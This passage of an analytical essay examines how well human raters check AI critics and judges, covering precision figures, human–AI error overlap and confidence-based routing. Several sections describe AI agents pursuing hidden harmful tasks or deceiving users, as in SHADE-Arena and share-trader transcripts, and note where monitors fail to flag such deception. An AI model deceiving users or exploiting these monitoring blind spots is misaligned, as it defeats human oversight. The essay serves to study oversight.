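One remedy is to tell raters to delete a claim only if they can show that it is false. They would then keep more true claims, but also more false ones. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.8, the gain from filtering the 70%-precise critic falls from 0.115 to 0.053, but the break-even point rises to 95%. Requiring proof is therefore better than deleting on suspicion only when the critic is strong.

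### Why developers' reactions are weak evidence

Whether this matters yet depends on how precise critics are now. Code-review tools are the most widely used critics, but their published success rates mostly measure how developers responded to comments, not whether the comments were true.

At OpenAI, the person whose code is under review usually judges the critic's comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors made changes after 52.7% of comments overall, 53% of those on human-written code and 46% of those on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

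It's much more likely that these figures measure different things than that both measure precision, which would make one company's reviewer right about half the time and the other's right 99% of the time. An author can leave a correct comment alone because the problem is too small to fix, or change the code without checking whether the comment was right, especially since Codex often helps with the change and complying may be quicker than investigating.

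The lack of a mark is even weaker evidence that a finding is correct, because engineers also leave findings unmarked when they ignore them or never read them. Suppose 20 of every 100 findings are false and engineers mark one false finding in 25. They would mark 0.8% of all findings as incorrect, although 20% were. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings anyone assessed. Its reviewer may well be very precise, because several AI agents look for bugs and try to filter out false positives before posting, but we can't conclude that from the 1% figure. Developers may also trust these tools too readily, which Trębacz and colleagues call a serious risk.

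OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) provides better, more direct evidence because engineers had to judge each comment. Experienced software engineers rated the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They judged about 4% of the comments from GPT-5-Codex, a model trained specifically for code review, to be incorrect, compared with about 14% of those from GPT-5. This implies a precision of about 96% for GPT-5-Codex if only incorrect comments count as false positives, and a lower one if unimportant comments count too.

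Neither company has measured its reviewer's recall across all faults. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known issues their reviewer could find again, using comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had verified, so the test excluded any fault that the earlier reviewer missed or that people wrongly rejected. Anthropic reports no recall figure for its reviewer.

### Rates from people who checked the claims

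Even someone who examines every claim accepts some false ones and rejects some true ones, so the share they accept, pa + (1 − p)b, is not exactly the critic's precision. The rater with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5 would accept 81.5% of the claims from a 70%-precise critic, but only 95% of those from a perfect one. The accuracy of the rates below therefore depends on the accuracy of the checkers.

The GPT-5 paper checker is the clearest case. Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They counted a report as false if the original paper was correct. The checker was meant to report only objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second GPT-5 pass had already removed some false positives, so 83.2% is the precision that human checking could still improve.

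The researchers who built the checker were also the judges, and they might have been inclined to agree with it. They sampled only from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, which were about a quarter to a third of the papers at each of the three venues they studied. If those papers contain more real errors than usual, the checker's precision on an ordinary paper could be lower.

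This study did measure recall. The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors. A reviewer who kept 95% of the checker's true claims would reduce recall to 57%.

Many of the false reports came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root from a formula, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. A person can catch such errors by looking at the original paper, and Bianchi and colleagues say they were relatively easy to spot. They expect these errors to become rarer as models get better at reading documents. Human raters would then have fewer easy false reports to remove, but subtle objections to proofs would still need expert attention.

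Security researchers have checked many more claims. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and six outside security firms reproduce and assess the findings for it. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). A finding counted as false if the firm decided it was not a real bug. Real bugs counted as true even if someone had already reported them or the software's maintainers were unlikely to fix them. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may have misjudged some findings, and it gives no recall figure.

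The 94.2% confirmation rate may not apply to the unreviewed findings. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and about five in six of its 37,966 candidates had not had this review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* made the same point in May, when the firms had confirmed 90.8% of 1,900 findings and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The rate could have risen since then because the findings improved or because different kinds of findings were chosen for review.

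The rate also depends heavily on what counts as true. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical severity. The reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, agreed that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical severity. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, applied a stricter standard. Tenable's experts asked whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw and whether existing defences already dealt with it, and found that only a fraction of the model's findings were true exposures.

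FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI models. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It had not yet completed a thorough human review, but wrote, "We believe most are valid flags". Epoch AI then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). This case does not provide a usable figure for the precision of the flags.

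The final share is larger than the share flagged in May, but that doesn't mean every flag was right. The review may have produced more flags after the May notice, or people may have found errors that the AI missed. Epoch AI doesn't report how many flags its reviewers rejected, what they counted as a false flag, or how many errors remain. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, yet a large share still contained errors. People who overlook that many errors may be able to recognise one when an AI points it out, but not necessarily every time.

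### Where these rates fall on the curve

The table shows how good a rater would have to be for checking to help, if each confirmation rate is the critic's true precision. It counts deleting a true claim as equally bad as keeping a false one, ignores the cost of the rater's labour, and assumes that the rater deletes half of the false claims.

| What the AI claimed | Rate confirmed | Gain per claim if a = 0.95 | Share of true claims the rater must keep to break even |
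|---|---|---|---|
| This vulnerability is high or critical (May 2026) | 62.4% | +0.157 | 70% |
| This is a mistake in a paper | 83.2% | +0.042 | 90% |
| This is a vulnerability (May 2026, findings the model rated high or critical) | 90.6% | +0.002 | 95% |
| This is a vulnerability (November 2026, all severities) | 94.2% | −0.018 | 97% |
| This is a problem in a code change (GPT-5-Codex, September 2025) | about 96% | about −0.03 | 98% |

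The rater is still clearly useful for correcting overstated severity. For the paper checker, the gain from using a rater disappears if rejecting a real mistake is twice as bad as leaving in a false one. When the claim is only that a vulnerability exists, the rater must recognise at least 95% of the real ones to help at all. A security firm that reproduces the bug may manage that, but a contractor with an hour and unfamiliar code probably won't.

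None of these sources reports a or b. To measure them, researchers would have to give raters claims independently known to be true or false, such as accurate and inaccurate reports about planted bugs, and count how many of each the raters kept.

In security, labour already limits how much humans can filter. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and by November it had sent maintainers 1,862 reports that had passed the outside firms' check and 3,225 that had skipped it. Some maintainers had asked for the unchecked reports. They have to sort out any false ones themselves, although several maintainers told Anthropic earlier in the year that they were already severely short of capacity.

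## Where human and AI errors differ

Deleting false claims only corrects what a critic has already written. A person can also help by being right where the AI is wrong, but someone who answers 60% of questions correctly adds nothing to an AI that gets all of those right and more. The best data on this come from AI raters, not critics.

### The most a person can add

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same questions separately. On some questions both are right, and on some both are wrong. Shi and colleagues name the two remaining groups:

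- Opportunity: Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)
- Risk: R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

Now imagine a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. It gets everything that the AI gets right, plus the opportunity. Equally, it gets everything that the human gets right, plus the risk:

ceiling = AI accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + R

The perfect chooser therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by R, and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and R. When the AI is the better judge, that is always Ω. No real method can choose perfectly, since it would have to know the answers already, but Ω limits how much a developer can gain by picking between the two. (A person who talks a question through with an AI might reach a right answer that neither would have found alone, which this arithmetic doesn't cover.)

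A person can correct the AI only where it is wrong, so the share of answers a person can correct can't exceed the AI's error rate. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 short factual questions, such as the birth date of an Algerian artist, from an older OpenAI test that contained duplicates and wrong answers. They meant the questions to test what a model remembers without searching, and the best model they tried scored 55.6 out of 100. When Xu and colleagues used the questions, GPT-5-mini got 98.3% right, presumably because it could search the web. That left a person at most 1.7% of the answers to correct.

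The AI made three mistakes in 180 test questions, so even a perfect human partner could add only 1.7 points. Groups of lay raters got 81.7% right. If they were right on all three of the AI's mistakes, they were wrong on 33 questions that it answered correctly, and anyone choosing between the human and AI answers would have to tell those three questions apart from the 33. A single error in the answer key could also account for one of the AI's three apparent mistakes. Xu and colleagues left these test questions out of their attempts to combine human and AI answers.

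### Tasks on which both make mistakes

Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with more room for improvement, so they reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept those that resembled real safety work, had answer keys at least 90% accurate, and were hard enough that a screening model scored below 70%. The final set has 3,957 items from 8 datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items were cultural questions, factual questions and logic puzzles.

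The 416 raters came from the pool of people who do AI-related tasks on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Three people answered each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Other raters answered the same items with AI help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered each item five times, and again the most common answer counted.

Committees were more accurate than individuals on the cultural questions (71.0% versus 60.2%), so the human contribution in these results takes three people's time per item.

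The results for Sonnet were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | **12.7%** (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | **15.5%** (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The committees were right on about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, which is 12.7% of all items. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, so a person who always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the committees had it would score 78.0%. That is 15.5 points better than the committees, which scored less than 3 points below Sonnet.

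The opportunity would have been larger if the errors had been unrelated. Shi and colleagues write it as

Ω = Pr(human right) × Pr(AI wrong) − C

where C is the covariance of the errors, meaning how much more often both are wrong than they would be by coincidence. With unrelated errors, C would be zero and the opportunity would be 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. The actual figure is 9 points lower because some items are hard for everyone.

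### Why a person adds more than a second model

A developer who wants a second opinion could ask another model instead of three people. Shi and colleagues compared the two options on the 3,163 items they had set aside for testing, where Sonnet alone scored 67.0%:

| Sonnet's partner | Partner's own accuracy | Correlation of errors with Sonnet's | Ceiling for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 0.60 | 74.9% |
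| Human committee | 64.6% | 0.41 | 79.1% |

A correlation of 0 would mean that the two partners' errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that both failed on exactly the same items. Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate, but Gemini was right on only 24% of Sonnet's errors, compared with 37% for the committees. Replacing Gemini with people raises the ceiling by 4.2 points, even though the partner is no more accurate.

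The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On every dataset, they also got some items right that both models missed. The study doesn't establish why the models' errors overlap so much, but a likely reason is that developers train models on similar text with similar methods, while people draw on other experience.

This is a good reason to prefer a person as the second judge, but it doesn't yet justify the expense, because several more models would cost much less than three people and each would raise the ceiling at least a little. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and other pairs might overlap more or less.

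### When people are far behind

Xu and colleagues chose tasks on which evidence suggested that AI substantially outperforms laypeople. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, long stories with comprehension questions, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The 420 raters who passed attention checks also came from Prolific, and three to five of them answered each item.

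Excluding SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on the test items and the raters' majority vote scored 49.9%, a gap of 19 points. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items (the opportunity). If that figure applies to the same items, the model was right and the majority wrong on 27.9% (the risk), and the ceiling was 77.8%, almost the same as in the later study. But someone choosing between the two answers would face much worse odds. When exactly one side was right, it was the human about 24% of the time, compared with 45% for Sonnet and the committees in the study by Shi and colleagues.

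The raters in the earlier study weren't entirely independent of AI either, because Xu and colleagues let them use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. If some raters repeated a chatbot's mistakes, the 8.9% understates what people would have caught by themselves. The figure is too high if a different chatbot gave them the right answer.

### What people caught

Xu and colleagues found that people and AI differed most clearly in spotting manipulation. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tries to make a student do something unsafe. People and GPT-5-mini made almost none of the same errors on these. People noticed when the tutor steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats such as suspicious links presented as study material.

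SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent may carry out a hidden harmful task alongside its normal work, showed a similar split. People recognised behaviour resembling everyday fraud, such as social media manipulation. The model was better at noticing that an agent had allocated the wrong amount of money, which requires checking each action against the instructions.

On factual questions, all 12 items that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better when a question required several facts in sequence, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. On the other datasets, people tended to do well when a question called for intuition or familiar knowledge, but each dataset had only 5 to 14 such items.

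These patterns didn't seem to carry over to the new tasks when Shi and colleagues wrote them into instructions for choosing between human and AI answers. They therefore probably don't support a general rule that people should judge social situations and AI should check details.

The later study has its own patterns, and many are strikingly one-sided:

| Type of item | Only the committee right | Only Sonnet right |
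|---|---|---|
| Unsafe robot tasks, described in detail | 48 | 2 |
| Safe robot tasks, described in detail | 1 | 15 |
| Honest reports by an AI share trader | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive reports by an AI share trader | 0 | 4 |
| Cultural questions where Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural questions where Sonnet marked one answer true | 20 | 133 |

People refused more robot tasks than Sonnet did, both safe and unsafe, and Sonnet accused more traders of deception, both honest and deceptive. Some of this could reflect different thresholds for refusing or accusing rather than differences in what each notices. If so, a developer could get part of the benefit of adding a human rater by telling Sonnet to be more cautious about robot tasks and less suspicious of traders.

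Errors on the cultural questions may be even easier to fix. Each question lists several possible answers for the rater to mark true or false, and 93% have exactly one true answer. The 96 items where Sonnet marked more than one answer true and people corrected it make up about a quarter of the total opportunity in the test set. Telling the model that usually only one answer is correct might remove many of these errors without involving a person.

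### Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys

A large opportunity doesn't prove that people know something the AI doesn't. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right on half of the AI's errors. Pairing the coin with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would give an opportunity of 17.4% and a ceiling of 82.7%, higher than the ceiling for Sonnet and the committees. Nobody could reach that ceiling, because nothing about the coin indicates when it is right.

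About a third of the test-set opportunity beside Sonnet comes from two tasks with only two possible answers each: predicting which reply a user preferred, and judging whether a message is deceptive. The committees scored 46.1% and 46.9% on these tasks, no better than chance. They may have had real insight into some items, but one can't tell from the size of the opportunity. For the preference task, raters also lacked the earlier part of the conversation, which the original user had seen.

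Wrong answer keys can also make it look as if a human could correct the AI. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive only if the agent's hidden task succeeded. An agent that tried to do harm and failed therefore counted as innocent, and a model that flagged it was marked wrong. In a case that Shi and colleagues found, the answer key marked a model wrong for calling a transcript suspicious, although the transcript did contain the data theft the model described. A person who overlooked the theft would have been marked right, and the item would have counted as one where the human could correct the AI.

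In both studies, deception looks like a promising area for human judgement. The answer keys there are doubtful, though, and people sometimes do no better than chance, so the measured potential for human raters to help is less trustworthy than in the robot results. Even the robot results depend on few people, since all the unassisted answers about robot tasks came from only 11 raters.

### Why 8.9% and 12.7% are not a trend

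The first figure dates from May 2026 and the second from October 2026, but the studies used different models, tasks and raters, so they can't show that people are becoming more useful as AI improves.

The choice of tasks alone could produce the difference. Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which a model did badly, which guarantees plenty of errors for people to correct. High AI scores were their most common reason for rejecting a dataset. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, which would have limited the opportunity to at most 4.2%. Xu and colleagues instead favoured tasks on which people did badly compared with AI. They also left out SimpleQA Verified, whose test questions would have lowered their opportunity from 8.9% to at most 7.7%. Neither paper's figure estimates how often people could correct AI in ordinary rating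 work.

The two AIs' overall error rates were similar, at 31.1% and 34.7%. Human accuracy differed more, at 49.9% in the first study and 62.5% in the second. If the 8.9% covers the same items as the accuracy figures, human and AI errors were less correlated in the first study (about 0.29) than in the second. People in the first study could still correct fewer AI errors, because they were right much less often.

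Human accuracy also differed on benchmarks that both studies used. On FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that may require several searches, groups of raters scored 69.4% in the first study and 80.4% in the second. On SHADE-Arena they scored 42.2% and 61.0%. The test items weren't identical, but gaps this large suggest that recruitment, instructions and use of outside tools can matter as much as the choice of AI. To find a trend, researchers would have to test successive models on the same items and compare each with the same human answers.

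### How far behind can the person be?

With a perfect chooser, every useful answer from a person counts, however hard it is to recognise. A more realistic method weights each judge's answer by the judge's confidence. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when a person is still worth adding under such a method.

In one study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A Bayesian model, which updates the probability of each category as evidence comes in, then combined the judgements of two people, two networks, or a person and a network.

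The model assumes that each judge has an internal score for every possible answer. The right answer gets a higher score on average, but the scores are noisy, and two judges' noise may be correlated. The accuracy of a person and a machine together depends on

r = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here h and m measure how far the right answer stands out from the noise for the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. The pair is more accurate when r is higher. With two possible answers, the pair's accuracy is Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

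Steyvers and colleagues estimated ρ, the correlation between underlying scores, at about 0.4 for a person and a network, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. The 0.4 isn't comparable to the 0.41 from the safety tasks, which is a correlation in whether answers were right or wrong. Still, both studies found a lower correlation between people and machines than between machines.

To see what this is worth, take a question with two possible answers and an AI that is right 90% of the time. Using 0.4 for a person and an AI and 0.7 for two AIs, the formula gives:

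| Partner added to the AI | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| A person who is right 90% of the time | 93.7% |
| A second AI that is right 90% of the time | 91.8% |
| A person who is right 84% of the time | 91.7% |
| A person who is right 80% of the time | 90.8% |
| A person who is right 70% of the time | 90.0% |

When a person is as accurate as the AI critic, adding the person clearly helps more than adding a second AI of the same quality, because the person's errors are less correlated with the critic's. This advantage makes up for an accuracy gap of about 6 points, beyond which the second AI is more useful. At a gap of 20 points, the person adds essentially nothing, even when the two judgements are combined as well as possible.

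These are idealised calculations, but the experiment had a similar result. Steyvers and colleagues compared 320 combinations of networks, training and image distortion, and asked whether a person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is a stricter test than complementarity as defined earlier, which compares the team only with its own members. The mixed pair won only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within a "relatively narrow band". This limit applies whichever partner is more accurate. AlexNet, the weakest network, was sometimes so inaccurate that a person did better paired with another person.

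The committees in the safety study were within 3 points of Sonnet, so it makes sense that they were better partners than Gemini. The 19-point gap between lay raters and GPT-5-mini would be well outside the band in the two-answer case. This suggests that a second model about as accurate as the first would be a better use of money, though the raters could still be useful.

Reducing the correlation would widen the band. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person whose scores were completely uncorrelated with the AI's would still need to be right about 70% of the time to add as much as a second AI. The band narrows as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. With an AI that is right 99% of the time and the correlations from the experiment, a person would need to be right about 96.6% of the time to add as much as a second AI.

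## Giving the human only the cases the AI is unsure of

A real system can't be certain whether the person or the AI is right, so it usually chooses between them based on the AI's confidence. It keeps the AI's answer when that confidence is high and uses a person's answer when it is low. On one fact-checking task, this kind of routing made the combined answers 1.6 points more accurate than the AI's alone. On broader collections of tasks, the gain has been less than a point, mostly because the AI is often confident when it is wrong.

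### How confidence routing works

The procedure that Jain and colleagues used for fact-checking has four steps:

1. Run the AI on the same sentence 50 times.
2. Throw out badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 runs per sentence on average, and take the most common verdict as the AI's answer.
3. Take the share of runs that agree with that verdict as the AI's confidence. With two possible verdicts, this lies between 50% and 100%.
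4. Set a threshold. Above it, keep the AI's answer. At or below it, use the majority verdict of several people.

For example, if 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the AI's confidence is 61%. With a threshold of 62%, the sentence goes to people. If 21 runs called it accurate, the confidence would be 64% and the AI's verdict would stand.

Routing can only change the result on the items that people take, so

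gain over the AI = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy on them − AI accuracy on them)

When people rate only the cases the AI is unsure of, only their accuracy on those cases matters. Someone who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result by being more accurate on them. But if the cases are hard for people too, and people do even worse on them than the AI, giving them to a person makes the result worse.

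### A task on which it worked

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters decided whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict was the answer key. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web for evidence and judge each claim. The human verdicts came from 475 people on Prolific, whom the researchers had not selected for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence got an average of 5.5 human ratings.

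The people's majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Splitting the sentences at 62% confidence shows where people did better than the AI. The second row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
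| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People handled 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) and beat the AI on them by 10.8 points. Multiplying that share by that margin gives an overall gain of 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

The human ratings produced about 30 more correct verdicts. At the study's pace of roughly 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. Having people rate every sentence would take about seven times as long and give a less accurate result than the AI alone.

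The main weakness is that the researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. This probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences, but it's unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI. The researchers later collected new ratings from the same pool of people, who had become better at the task with practice. With the threshold still at 62%, routing reached 90.3%, which implies that people were right on about 78% of the sentences sent to them. The sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before, so we still don't know how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

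### Why calibration is not enough

Confidence scores can be good in two different ways. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Its confidence discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Routing depends on discrimination, as two made-up models show. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

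| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibrated? | Useful for routing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | No | Yes |

Model A's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which 30 answers are wrong. Model B is far too confident, but if a person checked only the answers it gave with less than 97% confidence, they would see all of its mistakes and none of its correct answers.

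The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores a perfect 1.

A developer can fix poor calibration afterwards by checking how often the model was right at each level of confidence and rescaling the scores to match. The usual methods keep the scores in the same order, apart from some ties, so they can't help with Model A. Xu and colleagues point out that rescaling can't recover information about which answers are wrong if the confidence scores contain none.

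Even when an AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong, sending those cases to people helps only if people are more accurate on them. Xu and colleagues picked out 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and its confidence still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.81. But on the 122 of these that they kept for testing, the human majority scored 35.2% and the model scored 37.7%, so handing all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. On the fact-checking task, though, people led by almost 11 points on the low-confidence items.

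The 0.81 may also overstate how well the model's confidence identifies wrong answers. The 191 questions came from eight datasets that varied greatly in difficulty, so the score could be high partly because the model was less confident on harder datasets. That difference in confidence would help to decide which datasets need people, but not which answers within a dataset are wrong.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem on items where at most three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's five answers agreed. On the cultural questions in this group, people alone were right 33 times and Sonnet alone was right 17 times. On the reasoning problems, people alone were right 11 times and Sonnet alone was right 17 times. The same level of disagreement among Sonnet's answers was therefore a reason to ask people about the cultural questions but to rely on Sonnet for the reasoning problems.

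### Smaller gains across many tasks

Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and averaged its stated confidence across the runs that gave its most common answer. They calibrated the scores and set the thresholds on 634 questions, then tested the result on another 952. Besides a simple threshold, they tried rules that also used people's confidence. One used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was both below its threshold and lower than the people's.

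The best routing rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The difference was four questions, three from the FACTS Search set of factual questions and one from a graduate-level science test. People were right and the AI wrong on about 85 of the 952 questions, so routing achieved very little of the possible gain. Routing kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of the questions.

The study was also too small to tell whether the gain was real. The researchers estimated its statistical power at 5.4%, which is the chance that a study like this would find a significant result if routing truly added 0.4 points. With no effect at all, a test at the usual 5% level would find one 5% of the time. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect the larger gain they expected from the fact-checking result. They collected slightly more than that but used 40% of them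 to set up the routing.

Shi and colleagues also tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–AI pair. They measured confidence by asking the model, by checking agreement among five answers, and by two related measures of how spread out the answers were. They used the scores raw or rescaled, and paired Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash with people who worked either alone or with AI help. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

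This sounds worse than it is for a developer who would otherwise use the AI alone, because "the better of the two" can be the AI on one dataset and the people on another. On the cultural questions, Gemini scored 67.0% and unassisted people scored 71.0%. Routing each question to whichever side had stronger internal agreement scored 70.0%, which was 3 points better than using the AI alone but a point worse than using only the people.

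Across all 3,163 test items, the same rule with unassisted people beat each model alone by about 0.9 points, raising Sonnet from 67.0% to 67.9% and Gemini from 64.9% to 65.7%. Both gains were statistically significant, so V, the marginal value of the human, was positive in this version of routing. However, a perfect chooser would have gained 12 or 13 points.

People could have corrected 418 of Gemini's errors, but the routing rule used the human answer for only 86 of them. Since the net gain was only 0.9 points, the rule must also have replaced nearly 60 of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones.

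The clearest successes in all three studies involve factual questions whose answers people can look up. In the latest study, Sonnet scored 81.2% on FACTS Search, unassisted people scored 80.4%, and the best routing rule scored 86.2%. But Gemini, a stronger model, scored 89.2% on the same questions. That left the same people less to correct, and routing added at most 0.4 points.

### Confident mistakes never reach a person

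Routing by confidence can't catch mistakes the AI is sure about, even ones that would be obvious to a person. On the fact-checking task, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold would have shown people more of these mistakes, but also many more sentences that the AI got right and people would often have gotten wrong. Above the threshold, the AI was about 10 points more accurate than people.

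The problem is worse for deception and manipulation, where developers most want a human check. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or rescaling GPT-5-mini's confidence in its judgements of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving or manipulating someone, and none had an AUROC above 0.53. They could test most of these methods on only 30 of their 306 transcripts, because they had the separate runs for only those. The one score they had for all 306 had an AUROC of 0.51. Routing by confidence left the AI's accuracy unchanged on all three deception datasets.

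SHADE-Arena was the worst of the three, where the model was highly confident but wrong about 40% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the doubtful answer key, in which case the model's confidence is more informative than it looks.

The household-robot tasks in the later study have less of that problem. Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe tasks on which Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people were right. Because ties in confidence went to the AI, the agreement rule never used the people's answers. The same happened on 18 tasks with Gemini. Across the robot tasks and two deception datasets, about 59% of the corrections people could have made were missed by both this rule and routing based on the question's content. On the other five datasets, only 3% of the possible corrections to Sonnet's answers and 4% of those to Gemini's were missed by both.

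The number of runs may explain part of the difference from the fact-checking result. With 33 usable runs, agreement can take many values between 50% and 100%. With five runs and two possible answers, it can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so slight doubt often won't show up. More runs might help, but they would cost more and wouldn't fix a mistake that the AI makes every time.

The fact-checker also had only one kind of task, and the researchers had trained it specifically for that. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated, and its accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence dropped. When a single threshold covers many tasks, the same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in each. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling improved calibration on average, but confidence was still off by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets.

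A critic could use a version of this method by sampling several critiques of the same answer and sending the answer to a person when the critiques disagree. That could work well for bugs that the critic notices in only some samples. But if every critique misses a bug, they all agree that the code is fine, so the critic looks most confident in a case where a person would have to find the bug unaided.

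### Other ways to choose

A rule that takes people's confidence into account can still fail, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Some of the reasoning puzzles in the study by Shi and colleagues ask which of three people are telling the truth. The rule that compared agreement overruled a correct answer from Gemini on six of these puzzles. On all six, two of the three raters had answered "unknown, unknown, unknown". They may have given up on the puzzle, but the rule treated their agreement as evidence.

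A trained rule can fail by learning to ignore either the AI or the people. Shi and colleagues fitted one model to predict when the AI would be right and another to predict when people would be. With Gemini, the resulting rule always chose the AI and missed all 418 possible corrections. With Sonnet, the rule used people's answers more often than simple comparison did. In all 83 extra cases, three raters had given three different answers, and using the people's answers corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

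A language model can also act as the router by reading each question and judging whether people are good at that kind of question, instead of relying on the AI's confidence. When Shi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4-mini, the results averaged about a point below the AI alone, a difference within the noise. The router also classified similar questions inconsistently. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions changed its choice on 20 of 54 truth-teller puzzles. Under one set of instructions, it described the puzzles as mechanical work, better suited to people, and under the other, it described them as formal reasoning, better suited to AI.

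A more promising approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which might reveal doubt that doesn't show up in its answers. This requires access that outsiders don't have for most leading models, so Shi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller one. One of the several predictors they trained was meant to learn directly from past items whether to choose the person or the AI. It chose the person 95.8% of the time. Compared with always choosing the person, it gained 36 correct answers from the AI and lost 23 from people, a net gain of 13 across more than 3,000 items.

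Another predictor seems to have mostly learned which datasets favoured people. It chose people for 96% of the robot tasks and 87% of the FACTS Search questions. Using the AI for the rest gave four more correct answers than using people throughout on the robot tasks, but 11 fewer on FACTS Search. No method consistently beat whichever of people or the AI did better alone on each dataset. We can't infer much from these results about what a stronger model's internal activity might show, especially since Qwen was so much weaker than people on some of the tasks that choosing people was nearly always right.

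### Routing preference labels

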